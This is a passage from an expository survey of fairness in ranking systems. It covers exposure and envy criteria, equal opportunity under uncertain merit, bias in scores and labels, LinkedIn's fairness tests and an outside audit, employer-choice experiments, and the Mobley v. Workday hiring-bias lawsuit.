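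The third premise requires relevance to have a meaningful zero, which a probability has but a star rating doesn't. Suppose two articles are rated 4 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. If we divide the ratings by 5, as Singh and Joachims did with their news data, the higher-rated article deserves twice as much exposure as the other. If we measure from the bottom of the scale instead, it deserves three times as much, and the idea of equity doesn't determine which ratio is right.

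The fourth premise gives poor results on long lists with many candidates of low relevance. If one candidate has a relevance of 0.9 and ninety others have 0.01 each, the ninety together deserve as much exposure as the one. A service that shows a single result would then have to show one of the ninety in half of all searches, and the chance of a suitable result would fall from 90% to about 46%. A seller could also gain by listing the same product twice, since each copy would earn its own exposure.

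Proportionality is easier to justify when the results should represent something. Singh and Joachims give the example of an image search for "CEO", whose results people may take as a sample of the world's chief executives. In hiring, proportionality seems a reasonable default for a short list of plausible candidates. But the argument for preferring it to other rules that increase exposure gradually with merit is weak, and a platform that adopts it is still choosing among them.

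Sometimes no lottery can make exposure proportional to merit. For groups of a given size, the ratio of average exposures is highest when one group takes all the top places. With three people in each group and logarithmic weights, that maximum is 1.82. In the case where the women's relevances are 0.03 or less, the men's average relevance is 40.5 times the women's, so even putting all the men first gives the women far more than their proportional share. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from neither group to push the women further down, but logarithmic weights fall so slowly that the women would have to start around place 10¹⁷. If the weights dropped to zero at some depth, a few extra candidates would be enough.

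The opposite problem arises when one person deserves more attention than the first place draws. If the first place draws half of all attention, nobody can receive more than half, even if they are ten times as relevant as everyone else combined. In general, the k most deserving people cannot together receive more attention than the first k places draw.

### Envy

Envy-freeness requires that nobody prefer another person's treatment to their own. Within one search, this means exposure cannot depend on merit. More exposure brings any relevant candidate more clicks, so whoever has less exposure envies whoever has more, and only equal exposure satisfies everyone. Across several searches, exposure can depend on merit, because people benefit most from exposure in the searches where they are relevant. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) takes this approach and bases individual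 fairness on impact.

Proportional exposure can still leave one provider envying another. Suppose a site sends each customer to one electrician, and half the customers want rewiring while half want solar panels. Electrician A suits 90% of the rewiring customers and 10% of the solar customers. Electrician B suits 60% of the rewiring customers and 40% of the solar customers. Their total relevance is the same, so equity of attention gives each of them half the customers. The split that serves customers best sends all the rewiring customers to A and all the solar customers to B. B would then prefer A's customers, because B suits 60% of them but only 40% of its own.

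For every two customers, one of each kind, the expected numbers of jobs are as follows:

| Rule | A's jobs | B's jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure, best for customers | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Highest product of A's and B's jobs | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Random assignment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under the first rule B envies A, because A's customers would bring B 0.6 jobs instead of 0.4. B would get more jobs even if the site ignored relevance and assigned customers at random.

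Maximising the product of everyone's benefits is a standard method in fair division. Here it moves a sixth of the rewiring customers to B, who then gets 0.5 jobs and would get the same number from A's customers. B therefore no longer envies A, and customers are only slightly worse off. But B now receives 40% more exposure than A, although their total relevance is equal. In this example, only a random split achieves both proportional exposure and freedom from envy, and it loses almost a quarter of the jobs. A platform therefore has to decide whether it is distributing exposure or the benefits people get from it.

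### Income

The value of exposure changes over time. A restaurant gains more from a top position just before lunch than in the middle of the night, and a news story gains most in its first hours. *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires income, rather than exposure, to be proportional to relevance over a series of rankings. The paper uses "income" for any measurable benefit, such as orders or revenue, and calculates it as exposure times the expected income per unit of exposure at that moment.

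The algorithm fills each ranking from the top. At each place, it weighs a candidate's relevance against how far the candidate's income has fallen behind, taking into account the candidates already placed. In one test on a standard set of search data, it reduced measured income unfairness from 24.2 under plain sorting to 1.2 and kept 88% of the ranking quality. The closest competitor reached 1.3 and kept 86%. On a larger data set, the algorithm cut unfairness by two thirds and kept 89% of the quality, while the competitor closest to it on fairness kept 69%.

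These experiments don't show how unequal incomes become when exposure is fair, because Li and colleagues adapted all the competing fairness methods to pursue equal income too. They also simulated the incomes by taking patterns over time from advertising and shopping records and assigning them to unrelated search documents. It is very plausible that exposure and income diverge, but the experiments assumed this.

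Equalizing income also raises again the question of what each restaurant deserves. Suppose two equally relevant restaurants earn €30 and €10 each time a user looks at their listing. To equalize their income, the site must give the second three times the exposure. That may be fair if the second earns less because the site showed it at bad hours. But if its dishes are cheaper or its photographs worse, the site is reducing the first restaurant's exposure to make up for differences that have nothing to do with the ranking.

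### Rankers that score one candidate at a time

Large systems usually rank candidates by a trained model's scores, often adding random noise to make the ranking a lottery. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues made it much easier to train such models for fairness in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026). Developers only have to write their fairness criterion as a function of exposure, and standard software does the remaining work.

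The choice of function still matters. Comparing ratios of exposure to relevance breaks down when relevance is zero, so Oosterhuis and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies instead, with the penalty

(exposure of i × relevance of j − exposure of j × relevance of i)²

for each pair. The two versions have quite different priorities. Take two equally relevant items, one with twice the exposure of the other. If their relevance drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the penalty based on ratios becomes 64 times larger and the one based on products 64 times smaller. A model trained on products will therefore do little about unfairness between items of low relevance.

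Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that scoring rules have a limit that better training cannot remove. They measure the gap between two groups' average clicks in each ranking shown. In some cases, no scoring rule achieves the best possible trade-off between this gap and ranking quality, not even one that uses every candidate's true relevance and group.

Scoring each person separately can fall short because fairness depends on who else is in the list. Suppose one woman and four men are all equally relevant. With logarithmic weights, the groups' average exposures are closest when the woman comes second, which gives her 0.63 and the men 0.58. But the scoring rule gives all four men the same score, so she comes either first or last. Adding random noise puts her second only some of the time. If fairness is averaged over many draws, as in Singh and Joachims's lottery,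 shuffling all five solves this case. However, Singh and colleagues found that scoring can also fall short when fairness is measured across searches.

Their alternative estimates relevance first and then arranges the whole list. It builds the ranking from the top, keeping the few most promising partial lists at each step. On artificial lists of eight items, keeping four partial lists came close to the best trade-offs among all possible orders. On lists of ten defendants from the COMPAS data, it matched or beat a trained scoring model at most settings of the trade-off. Like the linear program and the running accounts, it can only be as fair as the relevance estimates it starts from.

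## Equal opportunity in rankings when merit is uncertain

Relevance estimates can be less accurate for one group than for another. In classification, equal opportunity measures this by comparing the groups' true positive rates. A ranking has no yes-or-no decisions to calculate those rates from, so some researchers count how often the ranker puts the less relevant of two items first. Others calculate a true positive rate at every depth where a reader might stop.

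### Pairs in the wrong order

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a large recommender at Google. They measured how often the ranker places an item the user clicks above another candidate the user doesn't click. Pairwise fairness requires this rate to be the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. To avoid rewarding clickbait, they compared only clicks that led to the same amount of engagement, such as reading time.

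Their example has three items from group A and three from group B:

| Ranking | Clicked | Correct pairs | Within the group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Both clicked items come fourth, so the overall accuracy is the same. But the second ranking puts everything from group B at the bottom even though the user wanted something from B. Beutel and colleagues therefore split the criterion into a within-group version, which compares clicked items only with unclicked items from their own group, and a between-group version, which compares them only with unclicked items from the other group.

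Ordinary click records are a poor basis for these figures because they depend on what the recommender showed and where. For a small share of requests, the recommender therefore showed two randomly chosen candidates in second and third place, in random order. Beutel and colleagues used half of these pairs to train a new model, with a penalty if it recognised clicked items from one group better than those from the other. They used the other half to test it. The group they wanted to protect, which they don't identify, made up about 0.2% of items. The table gives the percentage by which accuracy was higher for all other items:

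| Pairs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within the group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The within-group gap is probably less worrying than it looks, because excluding pairs of very similar items eliminated it in the old model. Part of the improvement between groups came from lower accuracy for the other items. Overall engagement stayed about the same in most live tests, but the group was too small to have changed it much.

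The new model also ranked the group's items above others more often than users preferred them, which suggests a conflict with calibration. A model that gives every item its group's average click rate is calibrated, but it ranks every item in one group above every item in the other.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, apply the between-group comparison to risk scores. The usual measure of how well a score ranks people is the chance that a random qualified person scores higher than a random unqualified one. Kallus and Zhou draw the two people from different groups. For the bank at the start, whose scores are calibrated and whose decisions satisfy equal opportunity, this gives the following chances (counting ties as half):

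| | Scores above a defaulter from the same group | Scores above a defaulter from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Repayer in group A | 80% | 97% |
| Repayer in group B | 87.5% | 72% |

The score ranks people more accurately within group B, but repayers in B do much worse when they compete with people in A. Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in a model they trained on the COMPAS data. Its accuracy was 0.737 among black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But a black defendant who did not reoffend ranked as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60% of the time, compared with 81% when the races were reversed. Northpointe had defended COMPAS partly by pointing to similar accuracy within each group, which does not measure how people rank against members of the other group.

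Rescaling the black defendants' scores brought both cross-group figures to about 0.72 and lowered overall accuracy only from 0.743 to 0.730. But the new scores are no longer calibrated, which matters if a judge reads them as probabilities. Kallus and Zhou offer their measure mainly for diagnosis and doubt that adjusting the scores is the right response.

### A group the model knows less about

Sorting candidates by probability can disadvantage a group even if the model's probabilities are correct on average. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, give the example of a medical trial. Group A has 17 candidates with health insurance and plenty of test results. Group B has 8 candidates without either. The expected number of eligible people, according to the model, is four in each group. In group A it is fairly clear who they are, and the four highest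 probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In group B no probability is higher than 0.6. Staff examine candidates from the top of the ranking down to find out who is actually eligible.

Sorting by probability gives the first four places to group A. If staff stop there, no eligible person in group B has a chance, because the model assigns them probabilities similar to those of the ineligible people in their group.

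Rastogi and Joachims compare this with a lottery that puts all 25 candidates in random order. The lottery is inefficient, but wherever staff stop, they can expect to have found the same share of the eligible people in each group. Rastogi and Joachims make this property their criterion. At every prefix of length k, the gap

R(A, k)/R(A) − R(B, k)/R(B)

should be as close to zero as possible. R(A) is the sum of the probabilities in group A, which is the expected number of eligible people there, and R(A, k) is the same sum for members of A in the first k places. Each fraction is the expected true positive rate if staff stop after k candidates, so the criterion amounts to equal opportunity at every depth. It works with a vague model because it requires only calibration within each group. The model has to be right about how many people in B are eligible, but it doesn't have to know which ones.

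The algorithm sorts each group by probability, then repeatedly compares the best remaining candidate from each group and adds whichever leaves the smaller absolute gap. In the example, starting with A's best candidate would create a gap of 0.9/4 and starting with B's a gap of 0.6/4, so B's candidate goes first. Adding A's best candidate then reduces the gap to 0.3/4. Third place goes to B and fourth to A.

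| First four places | Expected eligible from A | Expected eligible from B | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by probability | 3.3 | 0 | 0.83 |
| FA\*IR, protecting B | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Rastogi and Joachims | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.15 |

FA\*IR does badly here because it works with group sizes, and B is the smaller group. Allocating exposure in proportion to relevance leaves a gap of 0.58 in B's favour. The two groups have the same total relevance, so they must receive the same total exposure, and this puts B's 8 members in most of the top places.

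The gap is at most the average, across the two groups, of each group's highest probability divided by its expected number of eligible people. This bound is 0.19 in the example, and at most 0.01 if each group is expected to have 100 eligible people. Rastogi and Joachims also prove that the ranking finds nearly as many eligible people as any selection of the same length with an equal or smaller gap. After four places in the example, the shortfall is at most 3% of all eligible people. Wherever the gap is zero, no such selection finds more.

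They tested the method on artificial data, with one group whose probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and another whose probabilities were more or less vague. The total gap below is the sum of the gaps at every prefix. The gain is how many more relevant candidates a method finds than a random order does, also summed over every prefix.

| Method | Total gap, very unequal uncertainty | Total gap, similar uncertainty | Gain, very unequal | Gain, similar |
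|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and Joachims | 1.07 | 1.02 | 10.44 | 14.58 |
| Sorting by probability | 15.41 | 2.63 | 12.11 | 14.62 |
| FA\*IR | 13.33 | 2.95 | 11.98 | 14.62 |
| Exposure constraint | 9.23 | 3.26 | 11.59 | 14.62 |
| One random order | 5.96 | 6.49 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm unsurprisingly has the smallest gap, since that is what it minimises. The more informative result is that FA\*IR helps little when uncertainty is very unequal. However, the algorithm loses 14% of the gain from sorting, compared with 1% for FA\*IR and 4% for the exposure constraint. On American census data, with high income standing in for relevance, the algorithm's gap stayed close to zero even when measured with the true labels. FA\*IR and the exposure constraint were too slow to run on lists of that size.

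Another of their examples suggests how much extra reading this criterion can require. A college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. In the majority group, 1,000 applicants have a 90% chance of being qualified and 9,000 have a 1% chance. All 2,000 minority applicants have a 10% chance. If the college read applications in order of these probabilities, it would fill its places after about 556, none of them from the minority. To find equal shares of the qualified people in both groups, it would have to read about 1,300, and around 84 of the 500 students would come from the minority. The extra reading seems reasonable if reading an application is cheap compared with a place at college. If the ranking decided who got in, the same criterion would admit hundreds of unqualified people.

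The extra reading also produces labels for the group with the most uncertain predictions, which should make later models less uneven across groups. But the criterion helps whichever group is harder to predict, which may not be the disadvantaged one.

### A chance that matches the evidence

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, start from individuals instead of groups. They treat grades or ratings only as evidence about merit, from which a model derives a probability distribution over everyone's true merit. For every candidate x and every k, they require

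P(x is placed in the first k) ≥ φ × P(x is among the k best),

where φ is between 0 and 1. Full fairness means φ = 1, so someone with a 30% chance of being among the ten best must have a 30% chance of a top-ten place.

Suppose candidate *a* certainly has a merit of 1, while *b* and *c* each have a merit of 1 or 0 with equal probability. If ties break at random, *a* is the best with probability 7/12, and *b* and *c* with probability 5/24 each. Sorting by expected merit always puts *a* first, whereas full fairness puts *a* first with probability 7/12, which lowers the total expected merit of the first two places from 1.5 to 1.46.

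Thompson sampling, a simple procedure from bandit learning, satisfies the rule exactly. It draws one possible set of merits from the model's distribution and sorts the candidates by the drawn values. The same distribution defines each person's chance of being among the k best, so everyone reaches the first k places with exactly that chance. All fully fair methods give the same probabilities, because the required chances for each k add up to k and no one can receive more than their required chance. For lower values of φ, a linear program finds the lottery that serves the searcher best.

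Under this rule, unlike proportional exposure, two applicants with merit estimates of 0.80 and 0.79 deserve similar positions only because the estimates may be wrong. If the estimates were certain, the better applicant should always come first. The rule therefore uses only the order of merits and doesn't need a scale with a meaningful zero.

On film ratings, full fairness lowered ranking quality by less than one percentage point. In a field test at KDD, a data mining conference, 213 people saw papers sorted by estimated relevance and 248 saw sampled rankings. Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure. Both groups browsed about 10.8 pages, but users with sampled rankings read 2.7 abstracts on average, compared with 3.7 in the other group. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, though the test was too small to rule out a real loss.

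In theory, full fairness can make recommendations far worse. Suppose a job portal recommends one person and knows that a majority candidate has a merit of 1. One of 100 minority candidates is very slightly better, but the portal can't tell which, and the other 99 have a merit of 0. The majority candidate is certainly not the best, so the portal can't recommend them under full fairness. It must pick a minority candidate at random and will be wrong 99% of the time. Singh, Kempe and Joachims use a version of this example to argue that their rule gives the portal a strong reason to learn more about the minority candidates. That is a fair point if the portal can learn more, but the employer gets worse recommendations until it does.

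Sampling treats individuals according to the evidence, but it doesn't give groups equal opportunity. Eligible people in group B of the medical trial have weaker evidence in their favour, so they tend to reach the top less often than eligible people in group A. A typical sampled ranking has a gap of 0.29 after four places, though some of this is due to chance in a single draw.

### Bias in the scores

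Uncertainty makes a group's scores imprecise, while bias makes them systematically too low or too high. Suppose a model wrongly halves every probability in group B of the medical trial. Sampling then gives B's members too small a chance. Rastogi and Joachims's ranking stays the same, because halving both R(B, k) and R(B) leaves their ratio unchanged. But if the model underrates only some members of B, it can put the group's members in the wrong order, and the algorithm keeps that order.

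Reserving a place on the shortlist is a cruder remedy for bias. The Rooney Rule, which America's National Football League adopted in 2002, requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when such rules lead to stronger shortlists, rather than the weaker ones critics worry about.

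The model has r minority applicants for every majority applicant, and true quality has the same distribution in both groups. The chance that someone's quality is at least z is z⁻ᵃ, so a few people are outstanding. A committee divides every minority applicant's quality by b and shortlists the two applicants with the highest resulting values. If both are from the majority, then under the rule the committee replaces the second with the best minority applicant.

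The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. If the best majority applicant has an expected quality of Q, the second-best has (1 − 1/a) × Q, and the best minority applicant has r^(1/a) × Q. The reserved place therefore raises the expected quality of the shortlist if

r > (1 − 1/a)ᵃ.

For a = 2, this requires more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. For a = 1.1, about one for every fourteen is enough. When outstanding people are that far ahead of the rest, the best member of a small group is often better than the second-best member of a large one.

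With a finite bias b and many applicants, the condition becomes

r^(1/a) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−t) × (1 + t/(1 + c))] > t × (1 + c)^(−1−t),

where t = 1 − 1/a and c = r/bᵃ. The left side stands for the best minority applicant and the right side for the second-best majority applicant, counting only cases in which the rule changes the shortlist. For a = 2 and groups of equal size, the rule helps if the committee underrates minority applicants by a factor of more than about 1.85. With half as many minority applicants, the factor is about 2.9. With a quarter as many or fewer, no amount of bias is enough.

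These thresholds are high, so the model supports the rule in fewer cases than its advocates might hope. But the result depends on how quality is distributed. If quality has an upper limit and the groups are equally large, a reserved place helps under almost any bias once there are enough applicants. The model also leaves out other reasons for the rule. For example, meeting strong minority candidates might reduce the committee's bias, a possibility that *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) examines.

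### Bias in the labels

All of these methods depend on a record or judgement of who is relevant. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, in *Fairness in Ranking, Part II*, note that most merit-based measures treat the score as accurate. Suppose users would enjoy 40 items from each of two groups but skip half of those from group B because of the makers' names. The click data then contain only 20 relevant items from B. A ranker can place the other 20 last and still satisfy pairwise fairness, equal cross-group accuracy and the lottery criterion. More data from the same users won't help. Rastogi and Joachims assume that human reviewers recognise relevant people without error, so their guarantee would also fail if a reviewer were prejudiced.

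Singh, Kempe and Joachims concede that their rule gives unfair results if the distribution of merit is biased. They think disputes should be about the distribution, because an admissions officer who believes that wealthy applicants' test scores overstate their ability would have to say by how much, and others could challenge the figure.

But past decisions alone can't settle such a dispute. Suppose two groups send equally many applicants and the minority receives 20% of job offers. For a = 2, Kleinberg and Raghavan's method of estimating bias from past choices implies that the committee rates minority applicants at half their true quality. An unbiased committee would make the same offers if minority applicants were half as good. The method rules this out only by assuming that both groups have the same distribution of quality. Testing that assumption requires a measure of performance that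 doesn't depend on the committee's judgement.

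## What fair rankings do on hiring platforms

A fair ranking changes which candidates a recruiter sees first. Whether it changes who gets the job depends on what the recruiter does next, which the fairness criteria so far don't cover. Few studies have examined what happens after recruiters see the ranking.

### LinkedIn's test of its own ranking

In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, LinkedIn gave a random half a ranking with minimum shares by gender. The other half kept the usual ranking, which sorted candidates by how likely a model predicted they were to lead to a successful hire. Geyik and colleagues counted a search as representative if every prefix of its results met the minimum for each gender.

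| | Usual ranking | Minimum shares |
|---|---|---|
| Representative searches | 33% | 95% |
| Typical share of its target that the worse-off gender reached in the first 100 places | 77% | 99% |

The number of messages recruiters sent, and the number that candidates answered positively, changed by no more than 1%. Neither change was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the new ranking did little harm to LinkedIn's customers. It is much weaker evidence that women gained anything, because Geyik and colleagues report neither hires nor messages by gender. Suppose recruiters used to write to eight men and two women per search. The total would still be ten if the new ranking led them to write to seven men and three women, or if they scrolled past the added women and wrote to the same eight men and two women.

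LinkedIn has since shifted its emphasis to predictive parity, which is close to calibration within groups. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) make it the default standard for the model behind Recruiter. They place reordering candidates to make a list representative under a separate "product equity" strategy, along with prompts that alert recruiters when their results include few women. They concede that predictive parity alone may preserve the status quo.

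### An outside audit

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) checked the rankings without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates through Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product. It shows at most 1,000 results per search and hides the details of anyone more than three steps away in the account holder's network. The auditors needed complete lists to know women's share of all the matches, so they had a language model turn real job adverts into searches and narrowed these until fewer than 1,000 people matched.

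They inferred sex from first names, using American social security records and commercial name services. These labels agreed with a manual check of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time. Race was much harder to infer. Labels based on first and last names agreed with human annotators only 66% of the time with four categories and 72% with two (white and everyone else), so the findings on sex are more reliable than those on race.

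In nearly all of these searches, women held less than their overall share of the first 25 places, the first page of results. The gap had mostly disappeared by about the 75th place. Behzad and colleagues take this as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts its rankings by gender in some way. But the shares in any ranking approach the overall shares towards the end of the list, and six of the eight most complete lists had fewer than 200 candidates.

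For the 12 searches with almost no hidden candidates, they also calculated LinkedIn's own measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the worse-off gender's share to its target. LinkedIn had reported an average of −0.011 for the first 100 places, but the audit found significantly lower values after 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. This shows that the rankings were less balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but not that women did worse than they would in a random order. Because the measure is always based on the worse-off gender, chance alone pushes it below zero. If half the matches are women, a random order would average about −0.19 over the first 25 places. Better evidence that women did worse than chance is that they were consistently the worse-off group in these searches, whereas a random order would favour each gender about equally often.

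The auditors also repeated searches over five days and measured what share of the people near the top on the first day had later dropped out of the top places. For the first 25 and the first 50 places, this share was about seven percentage points higher for women. A recruiter who returns to a search after a few days is less likely to find the same women there than the same men. The auditors couldn't tell whether the women who dropped out had found jobs or the algorithm had moved them down.

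Other limits are harder for outsiders to overcome. The searches may not resemble real recruiters' searches, which recruiters usually refine after seeing the first results. Made-up profiles that differ only in sex would have allowed a controlled test, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks prevented this. Behzad and colleagues want LinkedIn to offer auditors test accounts that real recruiters can't see.

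### Whom employers choose

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju recruited 1,079 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten workers, one for a shopping job, one for event staffing and one for help with moving house, and chose four workers from each list in order of preference.

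The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the researchers picked lists in which most of the women ranked in the lower half. Participants saw how many tasks each worker had completed and figures for positive reviews and reliability. The researchers replaced the workers' names with common white names to keep race out of the comparison. Participants saw either TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a fair order made with LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm, which moved the women to second, fourth and sixth place.

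The table gives the percentage of women among the people chosen. Choosing without regard to sex, place or record would give 30%.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
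| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order helped women, mostly by making them the first choice more often. That matters a great deal if the employer hires one person and much less if all four get work. At least half of the gain in first choices came from abandoning TaskRabbit's order, since the random order produced that much of it.

The fair order's effect depended on the workers' records. In the list where men and women had similar records, it raised women's share of all four choices by about seven percentage points, averaged over the three jobs. Where the men had completed far more tasks, women's share rose by four points. Where the women's records were at least as good as the men's, their share rose by only one point, because women already received almost half the choices under TaskRabbit's order.

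The effect of the job is less clear. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a lasting preference for one sex, as in moving. But women's share of both first choices and all four choices rose most in moving. It stayed below their share in the other two jobs because it had started lower. The conclusion fits better with the results for lists where the men had much more experience. For those lists, the fair order raised women's share by two percentage points in moving and six in shopping, but that difference may be due to chance because only about 60 people saw each combination of list, job and order.

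The researchers also swapped the sexes, so that three men had the profiles of the three women. The fair order then raised the men's share by two to five percentage points. Under that order, the three men did better than the women had for moving jobs and worse for the other two jobs, which suggests that employers partly followed gender stereotypes about the jobs.

Some participants tried to balance the sexes themselves. A few deliberately passed over one group for one job and made up for it in another, which a rule applied to each list separately can't take into account. It is unclear how far these results apply to real employers, who meet candidates and face the consequences of their choice. The researchers picked lists that left room for improvement, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on a typical list.

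### What a single ranking leaves out

Patro and colleagues argued in a 2022 critical review of fair ranking that most work concentrates on one-off decisions and pays little attention to effects that build up over time. Behzad and colleagues take up this point and cite simulations of a system that recommends new contacts. In those simulations, giving groups equal exposure looked fair in total, but the minority's networks fell further behind in size over time.

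Employers can also unintentionally change LinkedIn's target through the filters they set. Suppose 70 men and 30 women match, and the recruiter adds a requirement that excludes a tenth of the men and half of the women. That leaves 63 men and 15 women, so the target for women falls from 30% to 19%, whether or not the requirement is relevant to the job.

Applicants also have a reason to adapt if a system rewards profiles that resemble the job advert, because they can move up by copying its wording. Those who know this will gain at the expense of equally good applicants who don't. Requiring a minimum share for each group does not prevent this among applicants in the same group.

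### Language models that rank applicants

Many matching systems now use language models to compare applications with job adverts. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested one such design in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Their ranker turns each application and advert into a list of numbers, then sorts applicants by how close their numbers are to those of the job. It does not discuss applicants or give reasons, as a chatbot might.

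The researchers had language models write 100 fictitious CVs for five jobs, including some that didn't fit the job. They then made versions with the same qualifications but added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. If the ranker ignores these signals, the versions should get nearly the same scores and ranks.

Changes in score and the share of people who kept their place on the shortlist were within the researchers' tolerance for all nine altered versions. A few results were borderline on two other measures: how far people moved in the ranking and the ranking's overall quality. One of these borderline results was for the neutral CVs, so an added signal can't have caused it.

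This is mildly reassuring, but only about one ranker on a small set of artificial CVs. The researchers didn't test race, although earlier studies they review found that names suggesting a person's race or sex changed language models' hiring decisions. Small average changes in rank can also matter when the shortlist is short, because a recruiter who reads only ten names won't see an applicant who drops from tenth to eleventh.

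### Selection rates in law

American employment law has its own measure, much like demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule, in federal guidelines from 1978, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group rate. A lower ratio generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, but not as proof of illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that the selection method is necessary for the job.

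Comparing the two genders' selection rates is a stricter test than comparing one gender's places with its target. In LinkedIn's usual ranking, the worse-off gender typically reached 77% of its target in the first 100 places. If each gender made up half the matches, the worse-off gender would hold about 39 of those places and the other about 61. If a place in the first 100 counted as selection, the ratio of their selection rates would be 63%.

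New York City has adapted this measure to tools that score people without accepting or rejecting them. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year and publish the results by sex and race. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides this by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The law sets no minimum for the ratio. Violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

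The median is a poor cut-off for a ranking. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, but the first 20 places could still go to 15 men and 5 women. For a recruiter who reads only those, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33.

Overall pass rates can also hide differences between employers. If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women at one firm, and the reverse at another, its overall rates for men and women are equal. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found a similar problem, in which a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

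Federal enforcement has meanwhile weakened. In April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact theory, which covers seemingly neutral practices that harm one group more than others. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* mentions the order in reporting on a private lawsuit that relies on the same theory.

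### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used the software rejected him more than 100 times. He alleges that its recommendations disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. One disputed feature compares an application with the job advert and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

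In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) is not a finding that Workday discriminated. The plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations at this stage, and the only immediate effect was that others could learn of the case. To establish disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and show that it caused the disparity.

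In a June 2026 ruling, Lin let claims under California law go forward, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). She also allowed the allegation that such tools can use signs like medical leave as a stand-in for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

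Workday denies wrongdoing and told reporters that its technology uses only qualifications, not traits such as race or age. Even if true, this doesn't fully answer a claim of disparate impact, because a measure of qualifications can disadvantage a group.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Workday then asked the court to make them sue individually, and not to let the plaintiffs represent potentially millions of applicants in their other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that there is no evidence its features ever scored most of these people, and that employers make the decisions. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled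 on these arguments, and the hearing is due on March 9, 2027.

Comparing the two sets of employers is sensible, but similar stories from both show little, because most applications fail at any employer. A real test would compare rejection rates by age, with and without the features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case do not include it.

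## Fairness to those whose items are recommended

A recruiter's search produces one list, and everybody on it competes for the same places. A recommender system makes a different list for each user, so how it treats a song or a seller depends on all the lists together. An item's exposure is the sum of what it receives in every user's list, and a provider's exposure is the sum over its items. An item's merit also varies by user, because a song that suits one listener may bore another.

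### One list for each user

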